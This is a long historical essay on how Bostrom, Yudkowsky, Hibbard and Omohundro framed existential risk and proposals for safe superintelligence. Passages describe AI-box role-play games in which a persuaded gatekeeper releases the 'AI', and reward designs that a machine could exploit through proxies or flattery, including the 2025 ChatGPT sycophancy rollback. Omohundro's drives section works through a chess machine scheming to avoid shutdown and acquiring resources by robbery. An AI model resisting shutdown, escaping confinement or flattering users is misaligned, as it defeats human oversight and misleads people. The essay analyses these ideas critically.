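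Joy became an investor in clean energy. The transhumanists he had criticised still read his essay, and Reynolds (2010), in *The futures that don't need us, that didn't happen*, called it the only cautious work on the reading list for that year's Singularity Summit. Joy had written in 2000 that he would be morally obliged to stop working on more reliable software if he ever came to believe that it made the world more dangerous. Lifeboat Foundation's *Laude × CSGE*, a recent notice of one of his talks, describes him as an investor in Nodra AI and an unpaid adviser to the company.

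## How did Bostrom make human extinction a subject of study?

Bill Joy took one of his estimates of the odds of extinction from the philosopher John Leslie, whose *The End of the World* (1996) was one of the few scholarly books on the subject. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit had already explained why extinction would be so bad. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people think the opposite. If the last 1% survived, about 48 million people in 1984, humanity could still have a future on a planet that should stay habitable for another billion years. Bostrom (2013) quoted this passage in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* to explain why extinction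 would be so much worse than the worst wars and plagues of the past.

Nick Bostrom's contribution was to group all the ways of losing that future under one name and ask what they had in common. He presented a draft of *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) to a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001, and he thanked Leslie, Hanson and Joy, among others, for comments or discussions. In the paper, he complained that there was more scholarly work on the life habits of the dung fly than on existential risks.

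### What he counted as an existential risk

Bostrom sorted risks by scope, meaning how many people they affect, and by intensity, meaning how badly they affect each one:

| | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Somebody steals your car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | An existential risk |

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He included the second outcome because a harm can be terminal without killing anyone. For one person, permanent brain damage or a life sentence is terminal because it ends the life that person hoped to lead. Bostrom classed a world war with conventional weapons, and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, as endurable because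 humanity could eventually recover, though both would be horrible.

He then divided existential risks into four classes. "Posthuman" here means far beyond present human limits of lifespan, intelligence and body.

| Class | What happens | Bostrom's AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly, by accident or through deliberate destruction | Someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator |
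| Crunch | Human life continues but can never become posthuman | None |
| Shriek | A posthuman world arises, but it is a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable | One uploaded person becomes superintelligent before anyone else and stops others from uploading |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation slowly and irrevocably loses almost everything we value | Machines that do nothing but compete crowd out those that also enjoy themselves |

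The crunch shows how much of the definition comes from transhumanism. Bostrom's examples include a religious or ecological movement that takes over the world and permanently stops technological progress, and "technological arrest", in which the posthuman world turns out to be too hard to build. Neither requires anyone to die early or even be unhappy. Bostrom accepted the implication that people who never developed advanced technology would already have suffered an existential disaster. By this definition, Joy's relinquishment would also be an existential disaster if it were broad enough and permanent. However, Bostrom thought crunches much less probable than bangs and didn't want them to dominate anyone's thinking.

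### Why ordinary precautions might fail

People already manage dangers such as fires, epidemics and car accidents. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, gave four reasons why existential risks are different:

- Nobody can learn from the mistake afterwards, so trial and error won't work.
- Human instincts and institutions developed in response to disasters that people survived, so they may respond too weakly.
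- Safety from extinction benefits everyone, whoever pays for it. Each country therefore has an incentive to leave the cost to others.
- Anyone who cares about future generations must count their losses too.

Trial and error is more useful than Bostrom suggests, because people can learn from smaller failures of the same technology. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 didn't end in nuclear war, but it frightened American and Soviet leaders into setting up a direct line the next year. A soft takeoff in AI would leave time for many such lessons, though a hard takeoff might leave time for none.

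### How he estimated the odds

Bostrom wrote that it would be "misguided" to put the probability of existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He gave no time frame, which makes the figure hard to use. A 25% risk spread evenly over one century is about 0.3% a year, but over a thousand years it is about 0.03% a year.

He described two ways to reach such a number. The direct way is to list the possible disasters, estimate how likely each one is and add up the probabilities. Bostrom made the list but ranked the items in rough order instead of giving them probabilities. Among the bangs, he ranked deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, then nuclear war, then the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and someone switches it off, and then badly programmed superintelligence.

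The indirect way is to reason from general facts about the world. For example, astronomers see no sign of civilisations spreading through space, so at least one step between a lifeless planet and such a civilisation must be extremely improbable. If that step is still ahead of us, we will probably fail at it. But Bostrom thought it could just as well be in the past, perhaps at the origin of life or of complex cells, so the argument says little about our chances. (It would say more if someone found that life had arisen separately on another planet, which he would have considered bad news.)

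Leslie had relied on the "doomsday argument", in which you think of yourself as a random pick from all the people who will ever live. You are then more likely to find yourself this early in history if few people come after you. Bostrom thought this reasoning didn't apply to our situation. His other indirect arguments don't give a number either, so the 25% was a personal judgement, as he said. He added that the subject would deserve serious attention even if the probability were 1%.

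### What he wanted people to do

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He contrasted it with the better-known rule "maximin", which is to choose the action whose worst possible result is least bad. He joked that maximin would have us all start partying, since nobody can rule out extinction completely and the worst possible result of every action is therefore the end of the world.

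Under maxipok, all okay outcomes count equally. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), argue that the differences between them can matter more than survival. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, and its future would then be half as good as the best possible one. The expected value is 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.40. A policy that raises the chance of survival to 81% increases the expected value to 0.405. A policy that instead makes the future 60% as good as the best one increases it to 0.48. Maxipok favours the first policy, although the second adds sixteen times as much expected value.

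The obvious reply is that no such policy exists, because people today can't lastingly influence how good the distant future will be. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, answers that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in during this century. One commenter on *Against Maxipok* objected that most bad lock-ins would leave the world less than a tenth as good as it could have been, and would therefore count as existential catastrophes. This objection may save maxipok, but only by making existential risk cover nearly everything that could go permanently wrong. Bostrom never specified how large a loss must be to count as "drastic".

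Bostrom's main policy proposal was "differential technological development". He thought people probably couldn't prevent a technology with large commercial potential, but could change the order in which technologies arrive. He argued that they should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. For example, governments could fund vaccines and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. At Stanford, Joy had asked Merkle about the same distinction between attack and defence.

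Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that having it early would reduce other dangers. A superintelligence could advise on policy and shorten the period in which people had nanotechnological weapons but no defence against them. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer, unless people wanted to reach superintelligence through uploading.

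This is a calmer version of Yudkowsky's plan to beat nanotechnological weapons with AI. It has the same weakness, since nobody has built those weapons, while the risk of getting a superintelligence's goals wrong remains.

Bostrom also supported the use of force. If one laboratory had built an assembler and others were about to follow, he wanted an international coalition to control the technology until defences were ready. Countries that refused to join would face persuasion, then threats, then a pre-emptive attack if nothing else worked.

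### The singleton

Bostrom's example of a whimper led him to another idea he used for years. Uploads and intelligent machines could copy themselves almost instantly, so they might evolve far faster than people. Some would spend part of their resources on play, art or pleasure. He called these "hobbyists" and feared that more single-minded rivals would outcompete them.

In an invented example, two groups start with equal wealth. One group's wealth grows by 2% a year, while the hobbyists' grows by 1.8% because they spend a tenth of their gains on enjoying themselves. After a thousand years the hobbyists' share has fallen from a half to about an eighth, but they are more than 50 million times richer than at the start, so this isn't obviously a tragedy. Bostrom recognised the difference between falling behind and dying out. He thought that if somebody enforced property rights almost perfectly,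 hobbyists might only fall behind, but that otherwise they would have to fear extinction.

A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing everyone else, but then societies without the tax would outgrow it. Bostrom concluded that the only solution might be a "singleton", a world order with a single independent decision-maker at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, and it could contain many groups and ways of life.

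A singleton could also cause one of the disasters in his table. Bostrom's examples of a shriek include a repressive world government and a small group that controls the first superintelligence and gives it the group's own values. A singleton powerful enough to protect the hobbyists could also eliminate them. He left open whether a singleton would ever form.

### Why safety matters more than speed

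For many transhumanists, delay was the great evil. Max More had accused Joy of ignoring everyone who would die of old age while the research stopped. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began with a much larger version of the same complaint, because he counted people who would never be born. He reasoned as follows:

1. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars.
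2. Computers built around a single star with advanced nanotechnology could perform 10⁴² operations a second. (This figure came from a manuscript by the futurist Robert Bradbury.)
3. Simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second.

Therefore:

10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at any one time

If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives a second, which Bostrom rounded up to 10²⁹. For readers who doubted that a simulation could be a person, he also calculated the loss assuming ten billion biological humans around each star, and it was still more than ten trillion lives a second.

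Although this argument gives utilitarians a very strong reason to speed up technology, Bostrom held that reducing existential risk should be their "priority number one, two, three and four", because a delay in settling space matters far less than never settling it at all. Suppose that a space civilisation would last a billion years. Raising the chance that it ever exists by one percentage point is worth 1% of that time, or 10 million years, which is enough to make up for a delay of 10 million years. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom concluded that one percentage point of safety is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

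This turned the transhumanists' argument for haste into one for caution. The more they hoped for from the future, the more they stood to lose by being careless. But this doesn't justify waiting millions of years, because other dangers continue in the meantime. If those dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction a year, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point. The delay makes people safer only if they use it to reduce the risk from AI by more than that.

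The argument also assumes that a life in the distant future matters as much as one now. Economists usually discount future benefits. At a discount of even 1% a year, a billion years of civilisation is worth only about as much as a hundred undiscounted years, so one percentage point of safety justifies a delay of about one year. Bostrom wrote that "some degree" of discounting wouldn't change how enormous the loss from delay is, but his figure of 10 million years depends on a rate extremely close to zero. Many philosophers think zero is the right rate for human welfare, since a person's pain is no less painful because it happens later.

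His most controversial assumption is that failing to create a happy person is a loss, even though nobody exists in the empty supercluster to miss anything. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being, still counts each unlived life as a loss. According to an encyclopaedia entry on the term, later writers generally use Bostrom's title, *Astronomical waste*, to mean the loss from never settling space, whereas he meant the loss from settling it late.

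### The Oxford survey of 2008

In July 2008 people who studied such dangers met in Oxford for a conference on global catastrophic risks. The organisers handed out an informal questionnaire that asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the median answers, including these:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
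|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnological weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| The biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| The biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All causes together | Not asked | Not asked | 19% |

The participants gave AI the same chance of causing extinction as of killing a billion people, whereas for other causes they considered extinction much less likely than a billion deaths. They seem to have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably go on to kill everybody. They also rated nanotechnological weapons as dangerous as AI, which few researchers would do today.

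The 19% became one of the field's most familiar numbers, but it is weak evidence. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are likely to worry about them more than most. Sandberg and Bostrom plotted each answer as a dot but didn't state how many people took part. They left out blank answers, although some may have meant zero. They also warned about optimism, pessimism and "unpacking bias", the tendency to give a higher total when a question lists the possibilities separately.

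The question was also narrower than Bostrom's concept of existential risk. A later survey, *Existential risk from AI survey results*, notes that the 2008 participants estimated only the chance of human extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100. They weren't asked about a world in which people survive under a machine with bad goals.

By 2013 Bostrom described estimates of 10–20% for this century as "fairly typical" among people who had examined total existential risk. In a note he cited this survey, an informal poll at a conference, and the British government's Stern Review on climate change. The Stern Review's 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, which makes 9.5% over a century, was an economist's assumption used to decide how much to discount the future, not an attempt to measure the danger.

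### Do people who may never exist count?

Many philosophers hold a "person-affecting" view, on which an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody who exists or will exist. On this view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but it doesn't matter that the galaxies are empty afterwards.

Bostrom considered this objection in 2003. Sudden extinction would cut about 40 years on average from six billion lives, which he thought comparable with tragedies such as poverty and disease. Reducing the risk would be very important but wouldn't automatically come before everything else. Even so, AI risk would not be a minor issue. If the 5% figure from the Oxford survey were right, and the disaster came while today's eight billion people were alive, the expected number of deaths would be 400 million. That is serious even without counting possible people, who matter for the stronger claim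 that a tiny reduction in risk outweighs almost any other good deed.

The person-affecting view also brings back the case for haste. Bostrom thought there was at least a 1% chance that some people alive at the time would live long enough to benefit from space settlement, perhaps for billions of years. These people need the technology before they die, so someone who cares only about them has to balance the risk of extinction against the risk that they die of old age first. Bostrom had noticed this problem a year earlier in *Existential Risks* but didn't try to resolve it. He wrote that if a desirable future has to include most people now alive, even a smooth transition to a posthuman world eighty years later would be a major existential risk.

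Bostrom (2026) returned to the question in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and found that, for existing people, even high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting". He compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. In a simplified example, people have 40 years left on average, and a safe superintelligence would give them 1,000. Building it would then give them a longer life expectancy than never building it, as long as the chance of death is below 96%.

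But people can also build superintelligence later, when it may be safer. As in the calculation about Joy's relinquishment, a delay helps even existing people if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than the share of them who die in the meantime. In Bostrom's models, the best course was often moving quickly to AI of roughly human ability and then "pausing briefly before full deployment", according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

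The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström called this accelerationism and found it "abhorrent" in present circumstances (Häggström, in *full speed ahead*). His alarm is understandable, since a hurried reader could easily take the paper as permission to race. But Bostrom hadn't withdrawn his earlier argument, and the two papers differ mainly in whose interests they count. According to a note posted with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he had also planned to analyse the timing that minimises existential risk, but left it out because the paper was getting too long.

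### Whose idea of a good future?

The most thorough attack on the concept of existential risk came from two researchers in the field, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp. When they posted *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), Cremer was at Bostrom's own institute in Oxford and Kemp was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In the published version (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), they argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated the field. They traced it to three beliefs: transhumanism, total utilitarianism, and strong longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future should often decide what we do now.

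Their best example was a world where people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's definition puts this in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, and they doubted that many people would agree. They are right about the definition. In 2013 Bostrom replaced "posthumanity" with "technological maturity", which means close to the greatest possible control over nature. But he still treated permanent failure to reach it as an existential catastrophe, comparable in seriousness to extinction.

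His revised version allows one partial reply. A civilisation only has to be able to develop the advanced technologies quickly, and doesn't have to use them, so people who could become posthuman but preferred not to wouldn't necessarily have suffered a catastrophe. Bostrom also argued that we may be badly confused about what is valuable, so we should keep our options open until we know better. This is as good a reason not to rush into the posthuman future as it is not to close it off for ever.

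Another reply is that people can want to prevent extinction without accepting all of techno-utopianism. Bostrom cited the philosopher Robert Adams, who saw humanity's future as a shared project to which we owe some loyalty. He also pointed to our duties to our ancestors and the wishes of people now alive. The argument from the number of future lives doesn't depend on space travel either. If eight billion ordinary people live on Earth at any one time for another 100,000 years, with lifespans of a century, there will be 8 trillion lives. Even if each counts for only 1% as much as a present life, together they should count for ten times as much as everyone alive today.

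Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral views condemn extinction, but deny that those views support Bostrom's other classes or his priorities. They therefore want researchers to study the causes of extinction separately from the ethics of what humanity should become. That separation would work well for much of the debate about AI. The Oxford survey had already included a question about the chance that AI would kill everyone, but none about what respondents thought of posthumans. The separation wouldn't settle whether to ban AI permanently, because a transhumanist may regard such a ban as a catastrophe while others may welcome it.

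Cremer and Kemp also objected to Bostrom's use of enormous numbers. He calculated that a billion people living on Earth for a billion years would make 10¹⁶ lives, so cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. Including simulated minds throughout the accessible universe makes the figures vastly larger. By the same arithmetic, you should give your wallet to a stranger who promises you quadrillions of happy days in return, because the size of the prize makes up for the tiny chance that he is telling the truth. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", and Bostrom admitted that he had no solution for extremely small chances. His defenders answer that the risk from AI isn't tiny. Cremer and Kemp call this a sidestep, and it does leave the general rule of multiplying tiny chances by enormous stakes undefended. But the answer is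 good enough for anyone who only wants to know whether to worry about AI and has good grounds for estimating the risk at a few per cent.

Cremer and Kemp were more persuasive on policy. Differential development requires people to predict which technologies will be dangerous years before anyone builds them, and then to adjust how fast each one develops worldwide. Cremer and Kemp asked why this should be easier than banning the worst ones. They pointed to a 1976 treaty against using weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have discouraged further research. Bostrom had argued in 2002 that a ban that failed even once would be useless against replicators that anyone could build without rare materials or a large factory. His argument, like Joy's similar one, is weaker for AI because inspectors can find the data centres.

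Finally, they feared that governments would use the threat of extinction to justify emergency powers. They cited nuclear weapons, which had given the American president sole authority to start a nuclear war. Bostrom had similarly warned in 2013 that people could exploit speculative risks to excuse aggression or restrict civil liberties. His plan for pre-emptive attacks shows how easily this might happen. He had ruled out waiting for proof of a danger because the proof might come only when the world ended, so the coalition would go to war over a danger that nobody had yet seen.

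## How did they think a superintelligence could be made safe?

A coalition like Bostrom's could at best delay a dangerous machine. To be safe, the machine would need goals that people can live with, and between 1998 and 2008 transhumanists and a few computer scientists suggested several sources for those goals. Designers could write them in, or the machine could work out for itself what is right, learn to value human happiness, or grow up among people as a child does. The suggestions differ most in what happens if the goals turn out slightly wrong.

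### From park benches to paperclips

In his 1998 comment on Vinge's essay, Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. He didn't expect it to revolt later in favour of a worthier cause, because he thought revolt was at most a tendency of human minds. He said a superintelligence could easily have the sole purpose of turning the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, but he found it hard to imagine why anybody would choose to build one like that.

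This overlooks the possibility that the goals people write into a machine will differ from the goals they have. Someone who has never wanted a park bench could still write a goal that is best satisfied by making park benches.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom used paperclips as his example instead of benches. A superintelligence whose top goal was to make paperclips would turn the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories, and would resist any attempt to change its goal. His theory of goals was the same as in 1998, but he had become less confident about the builders. He now listed among the main risks that a well-meaning team of programmers would make a big mistake in designing the goal system. He also feared that builders would make the machine serve only themselves, or that it would create a "false utopia" that looks desirable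 to us now but has lost something essential to a good life.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) later generalized these examples into the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. There are a few exceptions: a very simple mind can't hold a complicated goal, and a machine strongly motivated to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

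The thesis is only about which minds are possible. Bostrom added that it would be easier to build a machine that counts grains of sand than one with human-like values. Much of the worry depends on this second claim, which is less obvious now than it was in 2012, because engineers who train a system on human writing get one that can discuss kindness and fairness sensibly, though nobody has defined either for it. This ability doesn't show that the system will act kindly or fairly.

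Bostrom's remedy in 2003 was to make philanthropy the machine's top goal, with everybody getting a significant share of the benefits. He thought a friendly machine would stay friendly, for these reasons:

1. The machine judges every possible action by how well it serves the goals it has now.
2. Changing its top goal is one of those actions.
3. If it changed that goal, it would do less for the present one.
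4. So a machine that cares about people will choose to go on caring about them.

The argument requires a single, explicit top goal. Bostrom accepted that people may not have one, but he recommended building the machine with such a goal.

But by the same reasoning, a machine built to make paperclips would keep that goal, and a machine would defend a slightly wrong goal just as it would a right one. Bostrom suggested leaving part of the goal open by asking the machine to estimate how people would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time, with better memories and more intelligence. The makers would not have to settle ethics first, but they would still have to build a machine that wanted to answer honestly and act on the answer. Good's plan to ask the machine how to control it had the same problem.

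Bostrom didn't trust confinement either. He thought a superintelligence on an isolated computer, able only to exchange text with its handlers, might persuade them to release it. He cited "preliminary experimental evidence" from role-playing games in which Yudkowsky played the machine and a volunteer played its gatekeeper. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records two such games in 2002, and the volunteer let the machine out both times. The evidence is weak because the gatekeepers had little at stake and Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, but it does count against the claim that no sensible person would ever release the machine.

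In spite of these dangers, Bostrom still wanted superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", as a protection against nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive both dangers in succession. Suppose that nanotechnology carries a 10% risk of extinction and superintelligence a 20% risk:

- Superintelligence first: 20%
- Nanotechnology first: 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 28%

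These figures hold only if waiting doesn't make superintelligence any safer. If nanotechnology comes first and the extra years let researchers halve the risk from superintelligence to 10%, the total risk falls to 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19%, and waiting is slightly better. In 2003 hardly anyone was working on the problem, so a few more years might have helped a great deal.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

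Yudkowsky responded to the same 1998 discussion and came to the opposite conclusion about whether goals would last. In *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he argued that a superintelligence probably wouldn't keep an arbitrary goal people had given it. A self-improving machine would redesign itself repeatedly, and at any stage it might permanently drop a goal that had no justification. He thought a goal based on moral truth would survive each redesign, and he gave an 85% chance that such "logical" goals are certain to win beyond some level of intelligence.

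Yudkowsky's evidence was that intelligent people often replace the goals evolution gave them with their own. But evolution gave people many competing desires, so they can use one to overrule another. A machine with a single explicit goal would judge each redesign by that goal and reject any that dropped it. Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that even if moral truths exist, a machine might be superb at prediction and planning without the faculty needed to grasp them. Yudkowsky had noticed a real danger, though, which was that a machine could accidentally lose or garble its goals while rewriting itself.

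He listed sixteen ways in which superintelligences might leave human beings alone or keep our world going. The last was that they would keep the goals people had programmed into them. He called this "very slightly plausible" and too dangerous for anyone to try, but within three years he was trying to program such goals himself.

In the meantime, Yudkowsky still wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnological weapons did. He wrote in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) that humanity's best chance of survival was "creating the Singularity as fast as possible". His reasons were that a superintelligence, unlike a weapon, could have a conscience, and that about 150,000 people were dying every day. He even thought that creating a superintelligence certain to exterminate humanity might be a goal everyone could share, since dying to create something better seemed less pointless to him than dying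 of old age.

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) added a timetable. Yudkowsky wanted a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than people but can redesign itself, by 2010 and preferably by 2005. To get there, he hoped to start an industry in AI tools for programmers, because he thought people write software the way a blind painter paints. He guessed well about the industry, since programming has become one of the main things companies buy AI for. He also wanted his supporters to oppose any regulation of AI, or evade it if they lost, and he named Australia and China as places where the project could move.

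Yudkowsky and his two backers founded SIAI on 27 July 2000. The following spring, in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, he wrote that its long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by building the seed AI that would become the first superhuman AI. But he also mentioned research into Friendly AI, his name for an AI whose goals stay beneficial to people as it improves itself.

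According to the *Timeline*, the institute's tax forms for 2000 to 2006 state its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. That seems to contradict the usual story that SIAI at first cared only about speed. However, organisations file these forms after the year ends, so the wording for 2000 may reflect Yudkowsky's views by 2001.

Yudkowsky changed his mind gradually. When he revised *The Singularitarian Principles* in April 2001, he wrote that he had once been sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical", and that Friendly AI had made things more complicated. But he still called the old belief "probably true". In June he published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which treated benevolence as something designers have to produce and warned that an AI's psychology may be quite unlike ours. In a 2008 post, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalled that he didn't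 look back at his 1997 AI proposals and see what they would really have done until late 2002. So he seems to have been designing safeguards for more than a year before he fully gave up the belief that had made them look unnecessary.

Yudkowsky's design allowed for small mistakes in the goals the programmers wrote. The machine would treat those goals as evidence of what the programmers meant, so it would welcome corrections that a paperclip maker would resist. This is a clear improvement on a fixed top goal. But the programmers would still have to define "what they meant" correctly, and if they made a mistake in that definition, the machine might resist having it corrected.

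Three years later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), he revised the goal. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and act where those wishes agreed. This is close to the open-ended goal Bostrom had suggested the year before. Nobody has shown how a machine could calculate what people would want under these conditions, or that their wishes would agree on much.

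### Hibbard and the smiling faces

Bill Hibbard, the Wisconsin computer scientist who criticized Kurzweil's argument about values, wanted machines to get their goals from people's reactions. In a 2001 article, he proposed building simple machines that learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones as their basic emotions. The intelligent machines would be rewarded for people's happiness and penalized for their unhappiness. Hibbard also wanted them to predict future happiness, so that they wouldn't sacrifice people's long-term happiness for brief pleasure.

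Yudkowsky objected that the machine might learn the wrong lesson from its examples. In a draft chapter he showed to Hibbard, he told the story of an army that trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network did well in tests but failed in use. The photographers had taken the pictures with tanks on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky admitted that the story might be a legend, but real networks do make this kind of mistake.

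Photographs of smiling people similarly fit several definitions of happiness. One is "a person who is content", and another is "anything shaped like a smile". The difference hardly matters while the machine is weak, because the easiest way to get more smiles is to please people. It matters enormously once the machine can build things atom by atom. A smiling face made of 10,000 carbon atoms would weigh about 2 × 10⁻²² kg, so the matter in one 70 kg person would make:

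70 ÷ (2 × 10⁻²²) = 3.5 × 10²³ smiling faces

A machine that counts smiles would therefore have a very strong reason to replace people with tiny pictures of smiles. Yudkowsky repeated the objection in his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), adding that the method would appear to work at first, because its designers would see happy people and believe their experiments had confirmed the design.

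Hibbard replied that the comparison with tanks doesn't apply to reinforcement learning in general, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. He also thought that anyone able to build a superintelligence could make it at least as good as a human at recognising happy people, and no human would mistake a microscopic drawing for one. Yudkowsky answered, correctly, that the machine might tell the two apart perfectly well and still value the drawing.

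Hibbard's reply works only if the part of the machine that recognises happiness is as good as he assumes. In his 2001 design, engineers took that part from the simple early machines and built it, unchanged, into the intelligent ones. The goal would depend on the least capable part of the system, while the rest became better at exploiting that part's errors.

By the time of this exchange, Hibbard had already revised the design. His 2004 version had two layers of learning. People's expressions of agreement would train the machine to recognise happiness, and the happiness it recognised would train its actions. If the machine mistook tiny smiling faces for happiness, the mistake would be temporary, because people would disagree and the machine would learn from their disagreement. In 2012 he went further and proposed a machine that would at first only learn about the world and what people value.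 Later it would begin to act on the values people had held before it could influence them.

The last change addresses a weakness in the two-layer design. A machine rewarded for agreement may learn to get it through flattery or deception. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company said extra training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. It noticed the problem within days because users complained, which partly supports Hibbard's faith in correction, but more skilful flattery would have drawn fewer complaints.

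Hibbard wanted government regulation and thought it would need a mass movement behind it, like those for the environment and consumer safety. He did not want a complete ban, because he thought the technologies could give everyone a much better life. In his email of May 2006, he wrote that Yudkowsky had nothing but contempt for regulation. Hibbard believed SIAI meant to build a friendly AI that would take over the world before governments could react, and he thought this plan was very unlikely to succeed.

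Regulation has an advantage if the goals may be slightly wrong, since people outside the project can look for the mistake. In his 2008 paper *Open Source AI*, Hibbard argued for publishing designs so that many people could check them. SIAI, by contrast, planned by 2001 to use a private team. Publishing a design has a serious drawback, however, because a careless or hostile group can use it too.

### Omohundro's drives

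All these proposals tried to supply a good goal. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, asked what a self-improving machine would do whatever its goal was. He set out his answer in a paper of 2008 called *The Basic AI Drives*, and a few months earlier in *Foresight Vision Talk* (Omohundro, 2007). It goes like this:

1. A goal-driven system chooses the actions that best serve its goals.
2. Improving itself makes it better at every later action, so any sufficiently advanced system will try to do that.
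3. As it improves, it will remove inconsistencies that waste its resources.
4. It will end up acting as if it had a "utility function", a rule that gives each possible future a score, and choosing whatever it expects to score highest.
5. Under almost any such rule, it scores higher if it survives and has more resources.
6. It will therefore seek both, unless the rule specifically counts against doing so.

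Omohundro illustrated step 3 with a system that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. It would drive in circles forever, wasting petrol. If each leg costs $5, the system spends $15 on every loop.

Step 4 is harder to accept. Omohundro assumed that a system must be able to rank any two outcomes because it may have to choose between them. But people often choose between two jobs without thinking either is better, and they needn't lose anything as long as they don't swap what they have for something clearly worse. The example of circular preferences shows that a machine has a reason to get rid of them, but not that it will rank every possible future.

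From his theory Omohundro derived four "drives". The talk explains three of them, and the fourth, creativity, appears in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007), a report for *Reason* magazine on an earlier conference. Omohundro's favourite example was a machine whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible:

| Drive | Why it serves almost any goal | What the chess machine might do |
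|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The same resources achieve more | Rewrite its program to play faster |
| Self-preservation | A machine that is off achieves nothing | Stop people from switching it off |
| Acquisition | More resources achieve more | Break into a bank to pay for more computers |
| Creativity | New methods may work better | Invent new ways to win |

Self-preservation can arise without anyone programming it. In an invented example, a machine built to win games wins ten a day, and its owners plan to switch it off tonight. It can spend half of today on a scheme that has a 1% chance of keeping it running for another ten years. It would give up five wins, but ten more years would bring 36,500, and a 1% chance of those is worth 365 on average, so the scheme is well worth trying.

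Now suppose that the machine's goal is only to win as many games as it can today. It would still give up five wins by carrying out the scheme but would gain nothing, so it plays chess until its owners switch it off. The strength of the drive therefore depends on how far into the future the goal extends. Omohundro's conclusion is most convincing for machines with large, open-ended goals, though these may be the machines that companies and armies most want.

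Omohundro suggested that designers could write respect for property into a machine's utility function and teach it values such as love and compassion. He also wanted society to have a kind of constitution, with punishments for bad behaviour that outweigh what the offender could gain. He pointed out that about 3% of people are said to have no conscience, yet society keeps most of them in line. People alone would be too weak to police superintelligent machines, so other AIs would have to do it.

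Punishment restrains people without a conscience because each of them is far weaker than everyone else combined. After a hard takeoff, the first superintelligence might be too powerful for anyone to punish. After a soft takeoff, many AIs of similar strength might restrain one another with the threat of punishment, but people would then be relying on AIs whose own goals could also be slightly wrong.

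Bostrom took up the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* as the "instrumental convergence thesis". He credited Omohundro but disliked the word "drive", which suggests an urge. He noted that people have no drive to file tax returns but do so because it helps them do other things. He also allowed exceptions. For example, a machine might change its own final goal so that others could trust it to keep a promise.

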